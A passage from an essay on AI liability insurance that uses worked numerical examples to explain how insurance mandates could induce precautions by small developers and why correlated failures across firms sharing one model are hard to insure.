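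Insurance can help most where firms would otherwise take too little care, such as when a firm is too small to pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer with $200 million in assets could cause $2 billion in damage, and a $5 million precaution would lower the chance of that by one percentage point. The precaution would save the public $20 million on average, but it would save the developer only $2 million, because the developer can lose no more than its assets. The developer would therefore skip it. If the law made the developer buy $2 billion of cover, and the insurer lowered the premium by $20 million for taking the precaution, the developer would take it. An insurance requirement could work this way for followers that frontier laws exempt, if it applied to them.

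The insurer must also be able to observe the precaution and have a reason to care about it. Some insurers have instead encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information that could be used against them in court. Trout would also bar a developer from using an insurer it solely owns. He expects insurance to do less about small risks and faulty products, because customers and courts already punish those. This suggests that insurance would be less useful for policing ordinary users, since most of their AI failures would be of that kind.

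Firms that all depend on one AI model would be harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI fault. If the faults are unrelated, the insurer pays about $100 million a year, and rarely more than $120 million. If all the firms use the same model and any fault hits them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. Insurers would have to cap their payouts, get a government to share the largest losses, or require customers to keep a second model ready.
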